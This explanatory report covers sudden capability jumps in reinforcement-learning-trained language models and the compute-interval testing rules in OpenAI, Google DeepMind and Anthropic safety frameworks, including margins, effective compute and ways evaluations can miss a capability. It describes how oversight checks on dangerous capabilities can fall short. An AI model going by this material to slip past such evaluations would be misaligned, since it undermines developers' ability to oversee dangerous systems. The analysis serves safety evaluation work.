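Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced such a jump in *RL Grokking Recipe* with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write each factory as a program in a language invented for the experiment, so it couldn't have seen solutions during pretraining. In the main set of problems, 742 for training and 100 for testing, the factory had to accept only tapes containing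 a given pattern of colours.

Before training, the model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each. If that covers all 100 test problems, it failed 12,800 times, but its average pass rate could still have been about 1 in 4,000. Sun and colleagues then trained it with 48 problems per step and 16 answers per problem. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test case, the model made no progress.

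They next tried giving partial credit for the share of test cases passed. This score improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions. But when they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward from that point, the model eventually learned the task. It solved under 1 percent of the problems for about 450 steps, then its pass rate jumped and ended close to 100 percent.

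Similar jumps occurred with a different model of 14 billion parameters and on another task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. On this task, the model already had a few successes before training and needed no partial credit. Its pass rate jumped to about 70 percent near step 200. The published settings list a single random seed, so the experiments don't show how much the timing of a jump depends on chance.

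Partial credit would have been a poor warning sign. On a harder set of Manufactoria problems, it also rose a little and then stalled, but the model never produced a complete solution during that training. Complete solutions did appear on the easier set, and a developer could look for them without extra sampling. At 768 answers per step, 100 steps produce 76,800 answers, so a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 would give about eight successes. A steady rise in that count during the plateau might give some warning of the jump.

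The choice of earlier training problems mattered too. Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with practice on easier puzzles, followed by one of two intermediate sets of similar difficulty. The model went on to master the target problems after the set about matching colour patterns, but its pass rate stayed low after the set about treating colours as binary numbers. A developer who had tried only the second set might have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

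Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that a strong pretrained model never solves, because an average over many problems could hide jumps like these.

### From one run to a larger base model

Khatri and colleagues forecast Scout's results from Scout's own early training, without using the 8-billion-parameter model's curve. Their forecast extends a run that has already started, which is different from predicting what reinforcement learning will do for a base model that doesn't exist yet. They leave laws that cover model size and pretraining compute to future work.

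Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, test a forecast across model sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and fitted the share of wrong answers, L, with this formula:

ln L = −k(N) × ln C + E(N)

Here N is the number of parameters and C is reinforcement learning compute. The slope, k(N), says how fast the model improves, and E(N) sets the level of its curve. They modelled the slope as

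k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

so that it rises with model size and levels off at K. Fitted to models with up to 32 billion parameters, this formula closely predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model, which was 2.25 times as large. Predicting the model's actual score also requires E(N). The slope had already begun to level off beyond 32 billion parameters, and for part of the training the 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than the larger one at equal compute.

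Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining too. They used chess because small models can learn it with little compute and a program can check every move. They pretrained models on records of human games, trained them on examples of reasoning about positions, and then applied reinforcement learning with chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. The study covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

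Most of these runs ended before the pass rate levelled off. Shen and colleagues write that the sigmoid's ceiling can't be identified reliably from such runs, and only the runs of their 20-million-parameter model had enough data to fit it. For the rest they used a straight line:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is now the pretraining loss, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of reinforcement learning compute. The function f gives the pass rate at C_ref, and g gives the points gained per tenfold increase in that compute.

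Models with lower pretraining loss nearly always had higher pass rates after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 at a reference compute of 10¹⁶ FLOP and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster. Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and fitting it to the others. Given the omitted run's measured pretraining loss, the fitted law predicted that run well.

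This is encouraging because a developer could use the law as the second step of a two-step forecast for a larger model. But leaving out one run usually tests a prediction within the range of the other runs. Shen and colleagues also used the law to simulate models with up to 2 billion parameters, larger than any they had trained with reinforcement learning. They repeated the experiment on mathematics, with 14 checkpoints of one 1-billion-parameter language model, and found the same pattern. That supports the link between pretraining loss and later performance in text, but it doesn't test a change in model size.

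The law also leaves out the problems most likely to produce a jump. Shen and colleagues fitted it to puzzles of intermediate difficulty and excluded the hardest puzzles because their models rarely solved them. On harder puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent to one of the model's top three choices. In other positions, it strengthened the model's preference for a wrong move.

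## Testing at fixed compute intervals when the threshold is unknown

None of the methods described so far can reliably locate a sharp jump in a skill that every small model lacks. A developer can instead test the large model itself repeatedly as its training compute grows. If the tests are frequent enough and trigger early enough, the developer can act before the model becomes dangerous, without knowing the threshold in advance.

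Three developers included rules of this kind in their early safety policies, which are voluntary commitments about how a company will handle increasingly dangerous models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had such policies by March 2025.

### The intervals of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) commits the company to testing before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever "effective compute" more than doubles. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) aims for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) requires a new full assessment when effective compute has risen fourfold since the last one.

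| Developer | Rise in effective compute that triggers a test | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | more than 2 times | a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of finetuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of finetuning and similar improvements |

The blogger thezvi praised the doubling rule in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and pointed out that Anthropic had committed to test only at every second doubling.

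### Effective compute

Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more computation. By Anthropic's definition, it has risen by a factor of K if the new pretrained model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with K times its training compute. If a developer doubles its compute and also finds a method that gets the same results with a third of the compute, effective compute rises sixfold.

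Google DeepMind similarly uses scaling laws to combine model size, data, algorithmic progress and compute into one number, called effective compute. It estimates that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This is consistent with parameters and training text growing at the same rate, since model size would then grow with the square root of compute, and the square root of 6 is about 2.4. OpenAI used the term "effective compute" without defining it.

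To measure effective compute, a developer can fit a scaling law to its old recipe, find the compute at which that law predicts the new model's loss, and divide by the old model's compute. The result depends on the fit. The two invented loss curves from the discussion of badly tuned models, 1.5 + 2.5x^(−0.111) and 2.0 + 2.0x^(−0.151), were almost indistinguishable for x between 1 and 100. Suppose the last model the developer tested was at x = 100, with a loss of 3.0, and the new model has a loss of 2.8. Effective compute has then risen 3.6 times on the first curve and 4.3 times on the second, so a developer that reassesses after every fourfold increase would need a new assessment only if it had fitted the second curve.

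The choice of text also matters, because the same models can rank differently on web text and on code. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mixture of datasets related to the dangers it was watching for, such as coding and science. It called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric. Effective compute has to be measured with something that improves smoothly, because a test on which every model scores zero can't distinguish between them. Developers can therefore use effective compute to decide when to test, but not to predict the results.

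### Fewer tests or less overshoot

Suppose a developer has just tested a model and plans a hundredfold rise in effective compute. Testing at every doubling would take seven more tests, since 2⁷ is 128. Testing at every fourfold increase would take four, and testing at every sixfold increase would take three. If the model crosses the threshold just after a test, the overshoot, meaning how far past the threshold it is at the next test, can be almost a full interval.

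| Interval | Tests needed | Effective compute at each test (start = 1) | Largest overshoot | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 100 | 2 times | 3 months |
| 4 times | 4 | 4, 16, 64, 100 | 4 times | 6 months |
| 6 times | 3 | 6, 36, 100 | 6 times | 8 months |

The last column assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the combined rate for compute and algorithms estimated earlier. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval on a logarithmic scale, the median overshoot is the square root of the ratio between successive tests, or about 1.4, 2 and 2.4 times for the twofold, fourfold and sixfold rules. In any single case, the overshoot also depends on luck. If the threshold were at 17, testing would reveal it at 32 with the twofold rule, at 64 with the fourfold rule and at 36 with the sixfold rule.

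Longer intervals between tests are riskier when scores rise steeply. In the pooled public models, the fitted score on three-digit subtraction rose from 10 to 90 percent over a sixfold increase in compute. If compute grew sixfold between tests, the score on a skill like this could be 10 percent in one test and 90 percent in the next. If compute only doubled between tests, at least two tests would fall within the rise.

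More frequent tests take time away from other work. Anthropic wanted to finish each full assessment within about a month. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 20 months. A developer running month-long assessments at every doubling would spend seven of those months on them, compared with four under the fourfold rule. Anthropic had previously required an assessment after three months of finetuning improvements. It lengthened this to six months because the shorter period had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. If training continues during a month-long assessment, the model's effective compute grows by about 25 percent before the results are in.

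Within a single training run, equal ratios of compute can take very different amounts of time. If the run proceeds at a steady pace, the last doubling takes up half of it, the last fourfold increase three quarters and the last sixfold increase five sixths. A developer that tests a quarter of the way through and again at the end has followed a rule of testing at every fourfold increase, but it won't discover a jump in between until the model is finished. Testing saved checkpoints more often would shorten that delay without any extra training.

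A developer could also vary the interval. Under the 2024 policy, if a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. This helps when scores rise gradually enough to show that the threshold is near, but not when they are still at the floor.

### How large a margin must be

A shorter interval reduces the overshoot, but preventing it requires a test that triggers before the model reaches the dangerous level. Let T be the effective compute at which the model becomes dangerous, m the margin and k the interval between tests. The warning test begins to trigger at T/m. In the worst case, the developer tests just before that point, finds nothing and tests again k times later:

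latest warning = k × T/m

The warning always comes by T if m is at least as large as k. Google DeepMind set both at six. It planned to design warning tests that it was confident a model would pass at least a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of finetuning, before reaching the critical level. Anthropic's earlier policy combined a sixfold margin with a fourfold interval, so the latest possible warning would have come at two thirds of T, leaving some time to prepare safeguards.

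Such a margin is hard to set because, to know that a test will trigger at a sixth of T, the developer has to know how scores on the test relate to the dangerous capability several steps of scale later. Repeated testing was supposed to make much the same forecast unnecessary. Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin in 2024, saying that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine precisely how large the margin should be. It replaced the margin with informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next assessment.

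The amount of compute covered by a margin set in score points depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it succeeds at a task half the time. The table shows the model's score with less compute than it needs to reach that threshold, on two S-shaped curves. The steep one rises as fast as the curve for three-digit subtraction, and the gentle one about as fast as the curve for word unscrambling.

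| Compute, relative to the dangerous level | Score on the gentle curve (%) | Score on the steep curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| one sixth | 17 | 1.4 |
| one quarter | 23 | 3.5 |
| one half | 35 | 16 |
| equal | 50 | 50 |

A developer that acts when the score reaches 30 percent has 20 points left before it reaches 50 percent. On the gentle curve, those 20 points correspond to a 2.7-fold increase in compute, so testing at every doubling is enough. On the steep curve, they correspond to only a 1.4-fold increase, so the score could go from below 30 percent to above 50 percent between two tests, even at the shortest of the three intervals. The developer would have to act at 3.5 percent to be safe with a fourfold interval on the steep curve, and that score may be hard to distinguish from the floor in a short test.

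Finetuning the model during each test can give earlier warning, because finetuned models acquire a skill at a smaller scale than prompted ones. If finetuning brings out the skill at a third of the compute a prompted model needs, a developer that tests at every doubling will always see it in the finetuned model before the prompted model has it. With a fourfold interval, the warning could still come too late, when compute is already up to 1.3 times what the prompted model needs. The size of the shift varies by task, and even the best forecasts from finetuned models extended only to about four times as much compute.

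This extra margin disappears if the people the developer is worried about can finetune the model themselves. Anthropic assumed in its tests that attackers might steal a model's parameters, and Google DeepMind counted any capability that reasonably foreseeable finetuning or added software would produce.

### Improvements that add no pretraining compute

A model can also become more capable through later training, better prompts and new tools, none of which adds to its pretraining compute. OpenAI's 2023 policy describes a hypothetical case that a rule based only on compute would miss. A new prompting technique leads OpenAI's staff to forecast that cybersecurity risk will reach the highest level within six months, when a model already in training is finished.

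Each developer partly addressed this problem. OpenAI's rule also covered major algorithmic breakthroughs, and the other two counted months of finetuning progress. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no metric for these improvements.

Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after pretraining were worth a factor of 3 a year, or about 1.7 in six months. Because the two kinds of progress were counted separately, a model just short of both of Anthropic's triggers could have improved by about 4 × 1.7, or nearly 7 times, since its last full assessment. Anthropic also had to judge whether outsiders with moderate resources could push a model past a threshold after testing, and it admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

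### Capabilities that a test doesn't draw out

More frequent testing doesn't help if every test has the same flaw. A model may fail because it refuses to answer, it can't operate the tools, the prompt is poor, or the testers make too few attempts to see a rare success. A developer could repeat a flawed test seven times over a hundredfold rise in compute and find nothing each time.

The developers' replies mostly concern how hard they would try to draw out a model's capabilities. OpenAI planned to test versions of its models finetuned for particular kinds of misuse, with no safeguards in place. Anthropic planned to test models without the safety training that might hide a capability, and to give testers the resources a realistic attacker would have. It also required testers to check that a low score reflected the model's ability rather than a badly designed test. Google DeepMind listed better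 methods of drawing out capabilities as future work.

Anthropic's policy also required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This protects against an inconclusive test, but not against a flawed one that convinces the developer the capability is absent.

### Later versions of the policies

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect in July, does not include the fourfold interval. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but the policy does not define that phrase numerically. A similar rule applies to models it uses only internally, if they pose significantly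 greater risks of certain kinds.

Anthropic gives no specific reason in the policy for dropping the interval. It does write that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it rises twofold to fourfold in three to six months, so on average the new schedule isn't much looser than the old one. But a calendar rule doesn't limit the size of a single step, so Anthropic would have to recognise an unusually large one by judging the new model's capabilities. The reports also cover models already in use, inside or outside the company, so their schedule doesn't determine when to test a model during training.

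The other two intervals come from documents that their developers have since revised. Google DeepMind adopted a second version of its framework in February 2025. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policies, lists a requirement to test how close models are to critical levels. OpenAI published a second version of its framework in April 2025. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The twofold and sixfold rules are therefore evidence only of what the companies planned in 2023 and 2024.

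Earlier that month, several days of internal tests and expert assessments had led OpenAI to conclude that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached one of those thresholds. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. Because Astra already existed, the tests could guide how OpenAI secured it and whether to release it, but not whether to begin training it.
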